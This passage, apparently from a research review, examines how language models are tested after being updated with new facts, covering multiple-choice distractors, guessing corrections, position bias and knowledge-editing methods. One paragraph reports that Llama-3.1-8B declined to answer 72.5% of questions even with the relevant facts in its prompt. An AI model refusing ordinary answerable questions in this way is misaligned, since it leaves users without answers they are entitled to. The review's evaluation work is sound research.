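|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Plain | 0.5 | 84.8 | 14.7 |
| Llama | Rephrased articles | 0.3 | 77.7 | 22.0 |
| Llama | Memory conditioned | 0.8 | 83.2 | 16.0 |
| Mistral | Plain | 1.1 | 80.2 | 18.7 |
| Mistral | Rephrased articles | 3.0 | 80.3 | 16.7 |
| Mistral | Memory conditioned | 1.8 | 78.5 | 19.7 |
| – | Document lookup | 16.8 | 66.2 | 17.0 |
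| – | Right passages supplied | 69.6 | 25.5 | 4.8 |

After each of the three kinds of training, roughly 78 to 85% of the answers follow the old fact. The differences between the methods are small, and the methods rank differently than they did on the earlier tests. Memory conditioned training, which more than doubled Llama's score on the new-versus-old test, is no better here than the other methods.

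Document lookup also does badly, probably because the question doesn't name the entity and the search has little to match. Li and Goyal therefore supplied the right passages directly, but 25.5% of the answers still reflected the old fact. The model had the new information in its prompt and did not apply it, so neither storage nor search can explain these failures.

The "new" column may slightly understate how well the models do. A perfect list of Baillie Gifford's events might not mention the festival and would then count as "neither", but so would a list that omits the festival by accident. The share of acceptable answers therefore lies between the "new" figure and the sum of "new" and "neither", which is at most 22.3% for the trained models.

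Some of the figures in the paper are inconsistent. In the abstract, Li and Goyal put the best result of continued pretraining on the indirect questions below 2%, and they kept this claim when the paper appeared in July 2025, but their table has 3.0% for Mistral with rephrased articles. In the text, they give the range for the old fact as 78.5% to 83.2%, but the table runs from 77.7% to 84.8%. They also describe the other two shares as less than 20% combined, but the total reaches 22.3% in the table. None of this changes the conclusion that the models fail. The small scores need care, however, because one question out of 60 is 1.7%. A score of 0.3% is therefore possible only if they collected several answers to each question, and the difference between 0.3% and 3.0% could come from one or two questions.

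The difficulty extends beyond these 60 questions. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* introduces ImprintBench, which draws on news events, changes to open-source software and users' personal histories. Its tests include whether a model gives up outdated beliefs and whether it brings up a new fact when a question only implies that the fact is relevant. The paper reports systematic failures both in methods that train the model and in methods that look information up.

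### Later runs on other models

Llama-3.1-8B (2024) and the Mistral 7B family (2023) are small by current standards, with 7 to 8 billion weights. Li and Goyal note that larger models, which can memorise more, may respond differently to continued pretraining.

The closest study to a repetition is *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026), from the same research group. It trained four models on the Playground's invented articles. These models had already been trained to follow instructions, whereas Li and Goyal used the base versions of Llama and Mistral. Padmanabhan et al. tested their models on 500 multiple-choice questions, collecting five answers to each and counting the majority choice.

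They also proposed a new training method, context distillation with split documents. A frozen copy of the model reads the opening of an article and predicts the next sentence. The model being trained predicts the same sentence without the opening, and training moves its predictions towards the frozen copy's. To match them, the model has to store the content of the opening in its weights.

| Model | Untrained (%) | Plain training (%) | Context distillation (%) |
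|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 26.4 | 44.6 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.5 | 40.9 | 44.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 20.1 | 35.1 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.3 | 35.4 | 37.4 |

The last column includes only runs in which the model lost no more than about five points on each of three tests of general skill. The plain-training column has no such limit, and the losses there are large. Plain training cut Qwen2.5-7B's score on a mathematics test from 49.9% to 24.5% and its score for following instructions from 80.7% to 65.8%. Li and Goyal's check, which used only a test of general knowledge, would probably have missed most of this damage. When Padmanabhan and colleagues removed the limit for context distillation too, Llama reached 49.5%.

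Newer or larger models did not do better in this group. The newest, Qwen3-8B, finished last under context distillation, and the smallest, Qwen2.5-3B, finished first after plain training. It is also unclear which of the two multiple-choice tests the scores come from. Padmanabhan and colleagues describe the questions as a check on whether models put recent knowledge ahead of outdated facts, which suggests that the old fact was an option. But their untrained models scored between 15% and 26%, about the same as Li and Goyal's untrained models on the new-versus-distractors test. On the new-versus-old test, Li and Goyal's untrained models scored no more than 3.3%. Without knowing the options, we can't tell whether a score of 45% reflects a preference for the new fact over the old one or only recognition of the new fact.

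Padmanabhan and colleagues did not use the free-form or indirect questions, so we don't know what scores much larger models would get on them. Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, tested open questions on newer small models, including versions of OLMo-3 and Gemma-3, but their benchmark uses different material, invented events between 2030 and 2035 such as typhoons and a football World Cup. They designed these events not to contradict what a model has already learned, so most of them add a new fact rather than replace an old one.

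Even so, their results help interpret the Playground's lookup scores. Zheng and colleagues tried several methods that place relevant facts in the prompt without changing the model's weights. Llama-3.1-8B answered only 17.1% of the questions correctly on average, because it declined to answer 72.5% of the time, even with those facts available. A multiple-choice test would hardly reveal these refusals, because the model has to choose one of four options.

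## What does a right answer among made-up alternatives show?

The new-versus-distractors test leaves out the old fact, so a model can answer every question correctly and still give the old answer to an ordinary question. A right answer shows that the model rated the new fact as more plausible than three particular falsehoods. The model may have learned the fact from the evidence documents, but it could also have picked that option for other reasons.

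### Getting the answer right without learning the fact

Random guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time, but a model that knows the subject well can do better by elimination. In the Volvo question, it might know enough about the company's suppliers to reject the battery factory near Valencia, and enough about the car to reject the motor and the seat fabric. It would then pick the remaining option, the new operating system, without having read about it.

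The options can also contain cues unrelated to Volvo. One is length, since the Playground's rules make every distractor longer than the right option. Another is style, because GPT-4o drew the right option from the new fact and the distractors from a Wikipedia page. Position can matter too. GPT-4o was instructed to put the right option first, so a program has to shuffle the options before the test. Even after shuffling, some models favour certain letters.

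### Correcting a score for guessing

There is a standard correction for guessing. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share *s* of the questions and picks at random among *k* options on the rest. Its expected score is

*p* = *s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*,

and solving for *s* gives

*s* = (*p* − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*).

*None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025) uses the same formula, under the name Cohen's kappa, so that random answers score zero however many options a question has. Llama's best score on the new-versus-distractors test was 60.7%, after memory conditioned training and with a chain of thought. The formula corrects this to (0.607 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.476. By this estimate, the model knew 47.6% of the new facts and guessed another 13.1% correctly.

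The formula fails for untrained Llama, whose score of 14.2% without a chain of thought corrects to an impossible −14.4% of facts known. The formula assumes that a model without the answer picks at random, but untrained Llama chose the distractors more often than random picking would. Li and Goyal's True/False filter probably contributed, because it kept only new facts that the models had already labeled false.

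A better correction replaces 1/*k* with the score *b* of the same model before training:

*s* = (*p* − *b*) / (1 − *b*).

Untrained Llama scored 21.9% with a chain of thought, so the corrected value is (0.607 − 0.219) / (1 − 0.219) = 49.7%. The two corrections nearly agree only because 21.9% happens to be close to 25%.

A model that hasn't been trained on the new facts can also score well above chance. Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, had GPT-4 write 910 four-option questions about events in the United States between August and November 2023, after the training data of their three models ended. Without further training, the models scored 35.3%, 45.6% and 48.1%. Ovadia and colleagues suggest that the models reasoned their way to some answers or used older knowledge. They also propose that a model has some knowledge of a subject if it scores above 1/*k*,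 which is 25% for four options. By that rule, all three models had some knowledge of events that happened after their training data ended. After plain training on the relevant Wikipedia passages, Llama 2's score fell from 35.3% to 21.9%.

The table applies both corrections to four results. All figures are percentages. The last row shows Mistral after training on ten paraphrases of each passage.

| Test, model and training | Untrained | Trained | Corrected for chance | Corrected for untrained score |
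|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground, Llama, plain, no chain of thought | 14.2 | 20.0 | −6.7 | 6.8 |
| Playground, Llama, memory conditioned, chain of thought | 21.9 | 60.7 | 47.6 | 49.7 |
| Playground, Mistral, memory conditioned, chain of thought | 26.4 | 71.0 | 61.3 | 60.6 |
| US events, Mistral, paraphrases | 48.1 | 58.8 | 45.1 | 20.6 |

The chance correction hides a small gain in the first row. In the last row, it more than doubles the apparent effect of training, because it also counts questions that Mistral could answer before training.

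The second correction assumes that a model always picks the right answer when it has learned the fact, but it may have learned the fact weakly and still prefer a distractor. The correction also assumes that the facts a model learns are no easier or harder to guess than the ones it doesn't.

The least safe assumption is that a model that has not learned the new fact still scores *b* after training. Most of the Playground's training text is real news about the same entities, which could help a model rule out distractors. If a model that had not learned the new fact got 40% of the questions right after training, the corrected value for Llama would drop from 49.7% to (0.607 − 0.40) / 0.60 = 34.5%. To check this, one could train a copy of the model on the real news alone and use its score as *b*.

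### Choosing without seeing the question

Researchers can measure how much the options reveal about the right answer by hiding the question. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option from the options alone, then tested it the same way on questions it had not trained on. It got 39% right on MMLU, where each question has four options and guessing would get 25%. It got 41% right on MMLU-Pro, where GPT-4 Turbo wrote extra wrong options to bring the total to ten and guessing would get 10%.

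Machine-written options seem to make the problem worse. The YourBench tool uses a language model to write both questions and options from a document, much as GPT-4o did for the Playground. On YourBench's imitation of MMLU, the model that saw only the options scored 61%. A classifier can find regularities that a human reader would miss, so careful instructions to the writing model don't guarantee that the options are free of them.

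A cue can be present without a model using it. Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro when Chandak and colleagues prompted it with only the options, and 41% after training on such items. The Playground may be a similar case. Its question is always "Which of the following about [entity] is true?", and every option names the entity, so hiding the question would remove almost no information. The untrained scores, between 14% and 26%, are therefore scores on the options alone. They suggest that Llama and Mistral did not use the fact that the right option is the shortest. A stronger model might learn this cue from the four worked examples in the prompt, and a model trained on similar questions almost certainly would.

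Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, studied how models choose an answer when they see only the options. They gave twelve models 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks, and all scored well above chance. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions. The researchers also sorted 180 written chains of reasoning by strategy. The models recalled facts about the options, discarded false ones, looked for patterns, guessed the missing question or relied on shallow cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number.

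One of their questions asks what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Shown only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine because it was the only item that doesn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle.

When models answered ARC items correctly by guessing the missing question, their guess matched the original 83% of the time, compared with 9% when they answered incorrectly. Balepur and colleagues conclude that a good score without the question is not always a flaw, since many of the strategies models use draw on knowledge and reasoning that the benchmark was meant to test.

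This defence works for a test of general knowledge but not for a test of updating. Someone who eliminates three false claims about Volvo has shown knowledge of Volvo, which is what a general test is for. An updating test is supposed to show that the model learned a particular piece of news, and knowledge from before the update is no evidence of that. Elimination is therefore as much of a problem for an updating test as a length cue is.

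Models might also have seen the test itself during training. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) checked this by giving models four identical options and asking for the letter of the right one, which a model could know only if it had memorised the item. It found that memorisation did not explain the scores models got when shown the options without the question. Newer models may have trained on the Playground, so the check is worth repeating.

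### Moving the options and removing the right one

A model that recognises a fact should pick it wherever it appears among the options. Hanna and Feng (2026) tested this in *A, B, C, or Stable?* by rotating the options in 1,140 MMLU questions so that each option appeared in every position. GPT-4.1 mini changed its choice at least once on 20.3% of the questions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a version of one of the models that Li and Goyal trained, did so on 54.7%, although its accuracy was 59.1%.

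Some of Llama's right answers must therefore depend on the position of the right option. If a test spreads the right answers evenly over the four positions, the effects of position partly cancel out in the average score, but not for a single question. A list of the facts a model "learned" will therefore include many that it would miss with the options in another order.

Chain-of-thought reasoning raised Llama's accuracy by 6.5 points and made it about equally accurate for all four positions of the right answer, but the model still changed its choice on 53.3% of the questions. Similar accuracy across positions therefore does not guarantee consistent choices. Hanna and Feng also tried asking each question in all four rotations and taking the majority choice. Combined with reasoning, this gave the highest accuracy for seven of the eight pairs of model and benchmark. It takes four times as much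 computation, which matters little for a test of 1,000 short questions.

Scoring each option separately avoids the order problem but can produce ties. When the models rated one option at a time from 0 to 100, on 21.2% of the MMLU questions whether Llama was right depended on how ties for the highest rating were broken.

Sánchez Salido and colleagues took 13,346 MMLU questions and 950 questions from unpublished Spanish university entrance tests, and replaced the right option in each with "None of the other answers", which then became correct. Accuracy fell by an average of 57% on MMLU and 50% on the entrance tests. On the English version of MMLU, Mistral-7B-Instruct dropped from 59% to 18%, which is below chance, and OpenAI's o3-mini dropped from 89% to 65%. None of the models tested is newer than early 2025.

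They take the fall in accuracy as evidence that models answer largely from memorised associations, since a model that could rule out the other options would not need to see the right one. But they note that "none of the others" is rarely the right answer in real exams, and that models probably learned to avoid it. Both effects contribute to the fall.

For an updated fact, replacing the right answer with "none of the others" can help show whether a model found that answer by eliminating the made-up ones. The test should detect whether the model recognises the new fact from the training articles. A model that relies on recognition loses its main clue when the new fact is removed, but one that eliminates false claims can still answer. If a trained model still does well after the change, much of its original score probably came from elimination. A poor result is less informative, because the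 model may simply avoid choosing "none of the others".

*Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) compared five ways of presenting questions to 27 models on 15 benchmarks. Multiple choice was a good guide to how the models would perform in use, as long as they reasoned only before they saw the options. In the Playground, the models evidently could see the options while they reasoned, because some of their chains of thought only copied the options.

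A test could ask the model to answer from memory before any options are shown. In Hanna and Feng's two-stage version, roughly, the model writes an answer without seeing the options, and a language model then matches it to one of them. For GPT-4.1 mini on MMLU, this cut the share of unstable answers from 20.3% to 12.6%, with almost no change in accuracy. The Playground's question would need rewriting, however, because nobody can answer "Which of the following is true?" without seeing the options. "What has changed about the XC40 Recharge's software?" would work, but the model could infer from it that something has changed.

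### How strong should the distractors be?

A multiple-choice score depends on the wrong options as well as the right one. In *D-GEN*, Byun and Choi (2025) trained a Llama model to write wrong options and used it to replace all those in MMLU, leaving the questions and right answers as they were. Across 21 models, accuracy fell by about five percentage points on average, although what the models knew had not changed. Without worked examples in the prompt, accuracy fell from 63.4% to 57.3% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 59.1% to 54.2% for Mistral-7B, both base models that Li and Goyal also used.

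The models ranked almost the same in the two versions, with a rank correlation of 0.99. Scores on the same set of distractors can therefore be used to compare models even if the absolute scores mean little. The comparison is less reliable when a distractor has a special relation to the question, as the old fact does. For Mistral, replacing one invented option with the old fact changed which training method scored best.

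Test designers can judge in advance, at least roughly, how strong a distractor will be. In *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, a person marked some wrong answers beforehand as "partially valid", and therefore the strongest. On a set of 346 questions, models assigned these distractors a higher probability than the right answer about two-thirds of the time.

Byun and Choi measure the strength of a whole set of options with entropy. If a model gives the four options the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*₄, the entropy is

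*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ.

Entropy over the four options is zero when the model puts all its probability on one of them, and about 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 4) when it finds all four equally likely. Ideally, the options for an updated fact would have an entropy close to this maximum before training, and the model would score close to 25%. Entropy has to be read together with accuracy, because a low value can mean that the model is confidently wrong, as may well be the case for many items in the Playground.

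If the distractors are too weak, a model can succeed by elimination, while very strong ones can hide learning. Llama scored 20.0% after plain training, but might have scored above chance with weaker distractors. The score alone doesn't show how strong the new fact has become in the weights, only that the model now chooses it over these distractors more often.

### Comparing probabilities with many distractors

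Distractors can also improve a test in which the model never sees a list and only completes a sentence such as "India's head of state is". Orange's *Factual Knowledge Assessment of Language Models Using Distractors*, a 2025 project by the French telecoms company, gives three reasons why this can mislead:

- The model may go off the subject. "India's head of state is elected for five years" is a sensible continuation but names nobody.
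- There may be several correct answers.
- The same answer can take several forms, such as "Droupadi Murmu" and "President Murmu".

A program that looks for one exact name will count all of these as errors, although the model may have learned who the president is.

Another claim from Orange's project is that current methods often overestimate how well an update has worked. This can happen when a test only checks whether the new answer has become more probable than the old one. A model could pass by giving "Droupadi Murmu" a slightly higher probability than her predecessor, Ram Nath Kovind, even if it gave the prime minister, Narendra Modi, a much higher probability than either.

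The stricter distractor-based measure defines a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as India, head of state and Droupadi Murmu. A program writes the true sentence and several false ones that differ only in the object. The model counts as knowing the fact if it assigns a higher probability to the true sentence than to the false ones. The project pairs this measure with the real changes in WikiFactDiff.

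*Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks* (2025) adopts the same definition and samples up to 50 objects as distractors for a relation. All the distractors have the same type as the right answer, for example cities if the answer is a city, so the model can't rule out options by type alone. With 50 distractors, a model that ranked the candidates at random would put the right one first about 2% of the time, compared with 25% for four options.

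The measure suits updates that replace one name with another, which make up only about a tenth of the Playground. A new fact that is a whole statement about Volvo's software has no single slot to fill. Famous names may also be more probable than obscure ones, whatever the sentence says.

Length matters too, because the probability of a text shrinks with every word. Ovadia and colleagues score each option by its total probability after the question, and on the Playground this would favour the right option simply because it is the shortest. Dividing by length reduces the problem but doesn't quite remove it.

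Probabilities may also be a poor guide when a question needs reasoning. Chandak and colleagues measured how well several scoring methods agreed with a check of the model's own written solutions to hard mathematics problems. They used Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. Choosing the option with the highest probability scored 0.07, and ordinary multiple choice scored 0.26. Choosing the most probable option could work better for simple facts, which need less working out.

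### What the format is good for

Despite these problems, multiple choice has advantages for checking updates. Scoring is exact, so two research groups with the same outputs will count the same number of right answers. It needs no LLM judge, whose errors could differ between training methods. A model also can't earn credit with a vague reply or by giving several answers. Chandak and colleagues want most evaluation to move to free-form answers, but they still suggest reporting multiple-choice scores alongside free-form scores, because a high score from the judge without a high multiple-choice score would be suspicious.

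Multiple-choice testing takes little compute if the model answers with one letter, but it can lose this advantage when models reason before answering. Chandak and colleagues found that 17 models wrote longer responses to multiple-choice questions than to the same questions without options, often because they solved the problem first and then worked through the options when none matched their answer. Free-form testing could take less compute if a small model judges the answers.

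The strongest argument for multiple-choice questions is that they can detect weak learning. In *Systematic Assessment of Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2023), ChatGPT answered between 51% and 64% of multiple-choice questions correctly, depending on their wording, but only 2% to 20% of short-answer questions. Some of the gap comes from guessing, and some probably comes from the scoring, which looked for matching text and could miss a correct answer worded differently. Still, a gap this large suggests that the model could recognise many facts it did not produce unaided.

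Training a model once on five news articles may raise the probability of a new fact without making it the model's most likely answer. A multiple-choice question with four options can detect that shift, so a developer comparing two training recipes can see which one has begun to work.

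## What does a choice between the new fact and the old one show?

A model can pick the new fact from among invented alternatives even if it has learned it only weakly. The old fact is harder to reject, because the model probably saw it in many documents during its original training. If the weights hold both facts, a new-versus-old test measures which one the model prefers. In the Playground, Llama's best score fell from 60.7% to 45.1% when the old fact was among the options. A model that answers wrongly may never have learned the new fact, may have learned it but still favour the old one, or may take the question to be about a time when the old fact was true.

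### Comparing two probabilities

Researchers can compare the two facts without showing the model any options. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the editing method ROME and tested it on CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements to edit into a model, such as that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. Meng and colleagues chose statements that models rated as unlikely, because earlier benchmarks had often tested changes that models already rated as likely.

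Their efficacy score is the share of edits after which

*P*(new answer) > *P*(old answer).

A second measure, efficacy magnitude, is the average of *P*(new answer) − *P*(old answer). Before any editing, the efficacy score was 22.2% for GPT-2 XL and 16.3% for GPT-J, so in about a fifth of cases the models already gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one. ROME raised both scores to almost 100%.

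The score compares only the new fact and the old one. The invented probabilities below show how a model might continue the sentence "Pierre Curie's area of work is".

| Next word | Before the edit | After a weak edit | After a strong edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| physics (old) | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| medicine (new) | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.95 |
| chemistry | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| anything else | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.02 |

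Both edits count as successes, because "medicine" is more probable than "physics" after each one. But after the weak edit, a model that always gives its most probable word will say "chemistry". "Medicine" is ahead of "physics" there only because the probability of "physics" fell so far. The magnitude distinguishes the two edits, at 0.02 for the weak one and 0.94 for the strong one.

Real edits show the same gap. When Meng and colleagues reworded the prompts for GPT-2 XL, the editing method MEND made the new answer more probable than the old one in 65.4% of cases. On average, the new answer's probability was only 12.2 percentage points higher, including the cases where the old answer stayed ahead.

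The comparison also favours answers whose later words are easy to predict from the earlier ones. The probability of a long answer is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the question and the words before it. After "Massachusetts", a model gives "Institute of Technology" a very high probability whatever the question was. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) criticises the use of this comparison to check that an edit has left other facts alone, and the same objection applies here.

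In one test, Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 2,000 factual questions, and its own reply disagreed with the dataset's answer on about two-thirds of them. On those questions, the model still predicted 37.6% of the tokens in the dataset's answer correctly when it was given the earlier tokens of that answer. It predicted 40.6% correctly on the questions where it agreed with the dataset, so this way of scoring hardly separates what the model knows from what it doesn't.

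### Asking an edited model to choose

*The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared probabilities, free answers and choices for the same edits. It used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 1,000 questions from ZsRE, a collection of short factual questions. For the question of who discovered the asteroid 14 Irene, the unedited model's answer was "Aubert", and the new answer is the correct one, John Russell Hind. The "old answer" is therefore the model's answer before editing, and these edits correct errors rather than record changes in the world.

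To make sure the model's old answers were firm, the researchers had it write passages in support of each answer, then asked the question again with those passages in the prompt. They kept only the questions it answered the same way both times. Then they applied three recent editing methods, AlphaEdit, RLEdit and UltraEdit, which all aim to stay stable over many edits.

Their first measure is the likelihood margin, which they compute on the edited model:

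Δ = log *P*(new answer | question) − log *P*(old answer | question).

The margin is positive exactly when the edit would count as a success under CounterFact's score, and its size measures how far the new answer leads the old one. In the choice test, the model sees the question with the old answer, the new answer and "I am uncertain / not sure", and replies with a letter. A two-choice version leaves out the third option, so the model has to pick the old answer or the new one.

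| Editing method | Likelihood margin | Produced the new answer (%) | Chose the new answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18.1 | 33.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 14.40 | 78.0 | 79.4 |
| RLEdit | 8.17 | 72.5 | 41.9 |
| UltraEdit | 2.95 | 58.5 | 37.3 |

With AlphaEdit, the model gives the new answer to free-form questions about as often as it chooses it in multiple-choice ones. With RLEdit and UltraEdit, it often gives the new answer in free form but picks something else when the old answer is among the options. Gu and colleagues call this "surface compliance". If both columns cover the same questions, it affects at least 30.6% of them for RLEdit (72.5 − 41.9) and 21.2% for UltraEdit.

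The margins don't predict the choices well. If the logarithms are natural, RLEdit's margin of 8.17 means the new answer is typically about 3,500 times as probable as the old one, yet the model chose the new answer less than half the time.

It is unclear whether the last column comes from the two-choice or the three-choice version of the test. In the same experiment, the researchers also counted how often models moved away from "uncertain", which suggests the three-choice version. But the unedited model's 33.7% in the table is closer to its two-choice results in a separate check of the prompt wording. In that check, it chose the new answer about 38% to 41% of the time with two options and 50% to 51% with three.

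Whether RLEdit and UltraEdit helped depends on the baseline. Their scores are small gains against 33.7% but would be losses against 50%, and the paper does report elsewhere that both methods fell below the unedited model and chose "uncertain" much more often. Oddly, the new answer was chosen more often with three options than with two, though an extra option should take choices away from the others. The unedited model's preferences seem to depend heavily on the prompt, even for answers that had passed a test of how firmly the model held them.

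### Adding passages and editing again

Gu and colleagues then gave the model the same choice with a short passage added to the prompt. The passage supported the old answer, the new answer or a third answer that was not among the options. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the model chose the new answer.

| Editing method | No passage | Passage for the old answer | Passage for the new answer | Passage for a third answer |
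|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.7 | 14.0 | 88.5 | 31.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 79.4 | 5.9 | 93.5 | 53.6 |
| RLEdit | 41.9 | 15.9 | 89.1 | 36.6 |
| UltraEdit | 37.3 | 14.5 | 88.9 | 30.1 |

AlphaEdit scores best without a passage and worst with a passage supporting the old answer. Some drop is expected because models generally rely on documents in their prompts, but the edited model fell below the unedited one. Editing itself may have changed how the model weighs documents against its memory. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) reports such a change for unedited facts. After 1,000 edits, one model had the same MMLU score as before but was much worse at judging when to believe a document.

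Even irrelevant passages in the prompt cut the unedited model's choice rate from 33.7% to 17.6%. A passage about a Scottish country house can't change what the weights store about an asteroid, so the choice rate partly measures the effect of the prompt.

In another experiment, the researchers edited the same questions three times. The first round put in the correct answer, the second replaced it with a false one (for the asteroid, the astronomer Karl Ludwig Harding), and the third restored the correct answer. After each round, they measured how often the model chose that round's target.

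| Editing method | Round 1, correct answer (%) | Round 2, false answer (%) | Round 3, correct answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 79.4 | 56.6 | 56.8 |
| RLEdit | 41.9 | 8.4 | 27.8 |
| UltraEdit | 37.3 | 8.0 | 34.2 |

Gu and colleagues conclude that edited memories are more brittle than original ones, and that each edit leaves residues that make the next one harder. The third-round scores fit this conclusion, since no method got back to its first-round level. But by then the model had been through three rounds of 1,000 edits, and AlphaEdit in particular lowered the model's scores on general benchmarks as edits accumulated. General damage to the model could explain part of the shortfall.

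The second-round drop is harder to interpret. The unedited model chose the correct answers 33.7% of the time, and it had probably seen some of them in its original training. It would presumably choose a false answer less often, so 8% could be a gain or a loss.

### Does a low choice rate mean that the edit failed?

According to Gu and colleagues, editing methods get high scores because the model mimics the target answer while its underlying belief stays the same. They have good evidence that the old answer survives, and *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) supports them on this point. It found that ROME and MEMIT, a related method, leave the original facts in the weights and only keep them out of the model's answers. The researchers used a few edits to identify a small set of connections, and switching these off also brought back the original facts behind other edits.

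The evidence that the model has not learned the new answer is weaker. After RLEdit, the model gave the new answer to 72.5% of the questions and 64.8% of reworded versions, up from 18.1% and 16.3%. The weights must have changed to produce this increase. The model can recall the new answer but does not prefer it when both answers are shown.

Even if a model has learned the new answer, that learning may be shallow. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) asked models whether statements of edited facts were true, so that repeating the new answer was no longer the right reply. It concluded that editing ties the new answer to a question so strongly that the model disregards what the question means. A model might learn to say "John Russell Hind" after a question about 14 Irene without treating it as true that he discovered the asteroid.

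The choice test may also bring back the old answer by displaying it. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model edited to name Donald Trump as US president. It names Trump when completing "The President of the United States is", but returns to Joe Biden if the prompt first asks "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" They tried three kinds of opening: a question like this one, a short Wikipedia summary of the old answer, and the old answer's name repeated several times.

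The repeated name is the closest of the three to an option in a multiple-choice question, because it makes no claim. After edits with AlphaEdit, it brought back the old answer in 68.2% of cases, although every edit had succeeded on the plain prompt. A mere mention can therefore be enough to bring back the old answer, but the figure overstates how often this would happen in an ordinary sample, because Xie and colleagues kept only cases in which the old answer had already come back after an edit with at least one of three other methods.

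A multiple-choice question also displays the new answer, but the old one is probably the stronger cue, because the model learned it in many contexts and an edit typically teaches the new one through a single sentence or question. Users also mention outdated facts, as when they ask whether H&M still has shops in Moscow. Including the old answer in a test is therefore a fair way to measure what the model will say in such conversations, even if it doesn't reliably show whether the model has stored the new fact.

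Editing can also damage a model's ability to answer any multiple-choice question. Jung, Son and Lim (2026), in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, edited a Llama model thousands of times in sequence and gave it questions with four options: the old answer, the new answer, an unrelated answer and "uncertain". Their method trains the model on each edit together with a better and a worse reply to an unrelated request, such as a question about premature greying. They also ran the method without these pairs of replies.

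| Version | Produced the new answer (%) | Chose the new answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| With unrelated replies | 83.0 | 63.3 |
| Without unrelated replies | 82.6 | 1.4 |

Training on unrelated text, such as advice about grey hair, can't teach a model an edited fact, such as where jazz comes from. So the new answers were evidently in the weights of both versions, and the unrelated training preserved the model's ability to use them in multiple-choice questions. A score of 1.4% is far below the 25% expected from picking letters at random, so the model had probably stopped giving usable replies to this kind of question.

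An editing method called GRACE scored almost the same, 1.0%, for a different reason. It left the model's general abilities untouched, but the model produced the new answer only 3.5% of the time and mostly chose the old one. The choice score alone does not show whether a model hardly learned the facts or learned them but lost the ability to choose.

Damage of this kind probably doesn't explain the results for RLEdit and UltraEdit. When the prompt included a passage supporting the new answer, both edited models chose that answer about 89% of the time, as the unedited model did, so they could still read the options and reply with the right letter. A general benchmark such as MMLU would be a less direct check. It can miss damage, as it did with the model that kept its MMLU score but lost its judgement about documents, although *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (2024) found that editing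 harms different abilities to roughly the same extent, which suggests that MMLU would fall too.

The most likely explanation for the RLEdit and UltraEdit results is that the new answer is in the weights, but the model chooses the old one when shown both. That is a failure for a correction like the one about 14 Irene. If the old answer was once true, the model should keep it, and the remaining question is when to give it.

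### A question without a date has two defensible answers

The Playground's question is "Which of the following about [entity] is true?", which doesn't specify a date. The invented articles date their events between 2025 and 2027, but most of what the model has learned about the entity is older. A model that has learned both facts could reasonably choose either one. If it answers as though the year were 2023, the old fact is the better answer, but the test marks it wrong.

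To check that old facts survive training, Li and Goyal put "Today's Date: December 2023" in the prompt and asked whether each old fact was true. The trained models answered yes more than 97% of the time. Because the benchmark contains only old facts that the untrained models had called true, the models appear to have lost almost none of them in training. After memory conditioned training, Llama answered yes 99.4% of the time, but it chose the old fact in 45.4% of the undated questions that offered both the new fact and the old one. Those choices may therefore reflect uncertainty about which period the question refers to, as well as a failure to learn the new fact.

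A model that answers "True" to everything would also pass that check, so a sound test needs a second date. In multiple choice, a researcher could ask each question twice, once for December 2023 and once for January 2028, when all the invented events are in the past. The four possible pairs of answers have different explanations.

| Choice for December 2023 | Choice for January 2028 | Likely explanation |
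|---|---|---|
| Old fact | New fact | The model holds both facts and has them in order |
| Old fact | Old fact | It has not learned the new fact, or does not connect it with the later date |
| New fact | New fact | The new fact has replaced the old one |
| New fact | Old fact | It is guessing or ignoring the dates |

An undated question could easily give the same result for the first and third rows, since both models might choose the new fact even though only one of them still knows the history.

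A date in the question can be a cue. A model that has read none of the articles might guess from the year 2028 that the fact has changed and pick the less familiar option. The untrained baseline has to be measured on the same dated questions, or this guessing will look like learning.

### Testing the past and the present separately

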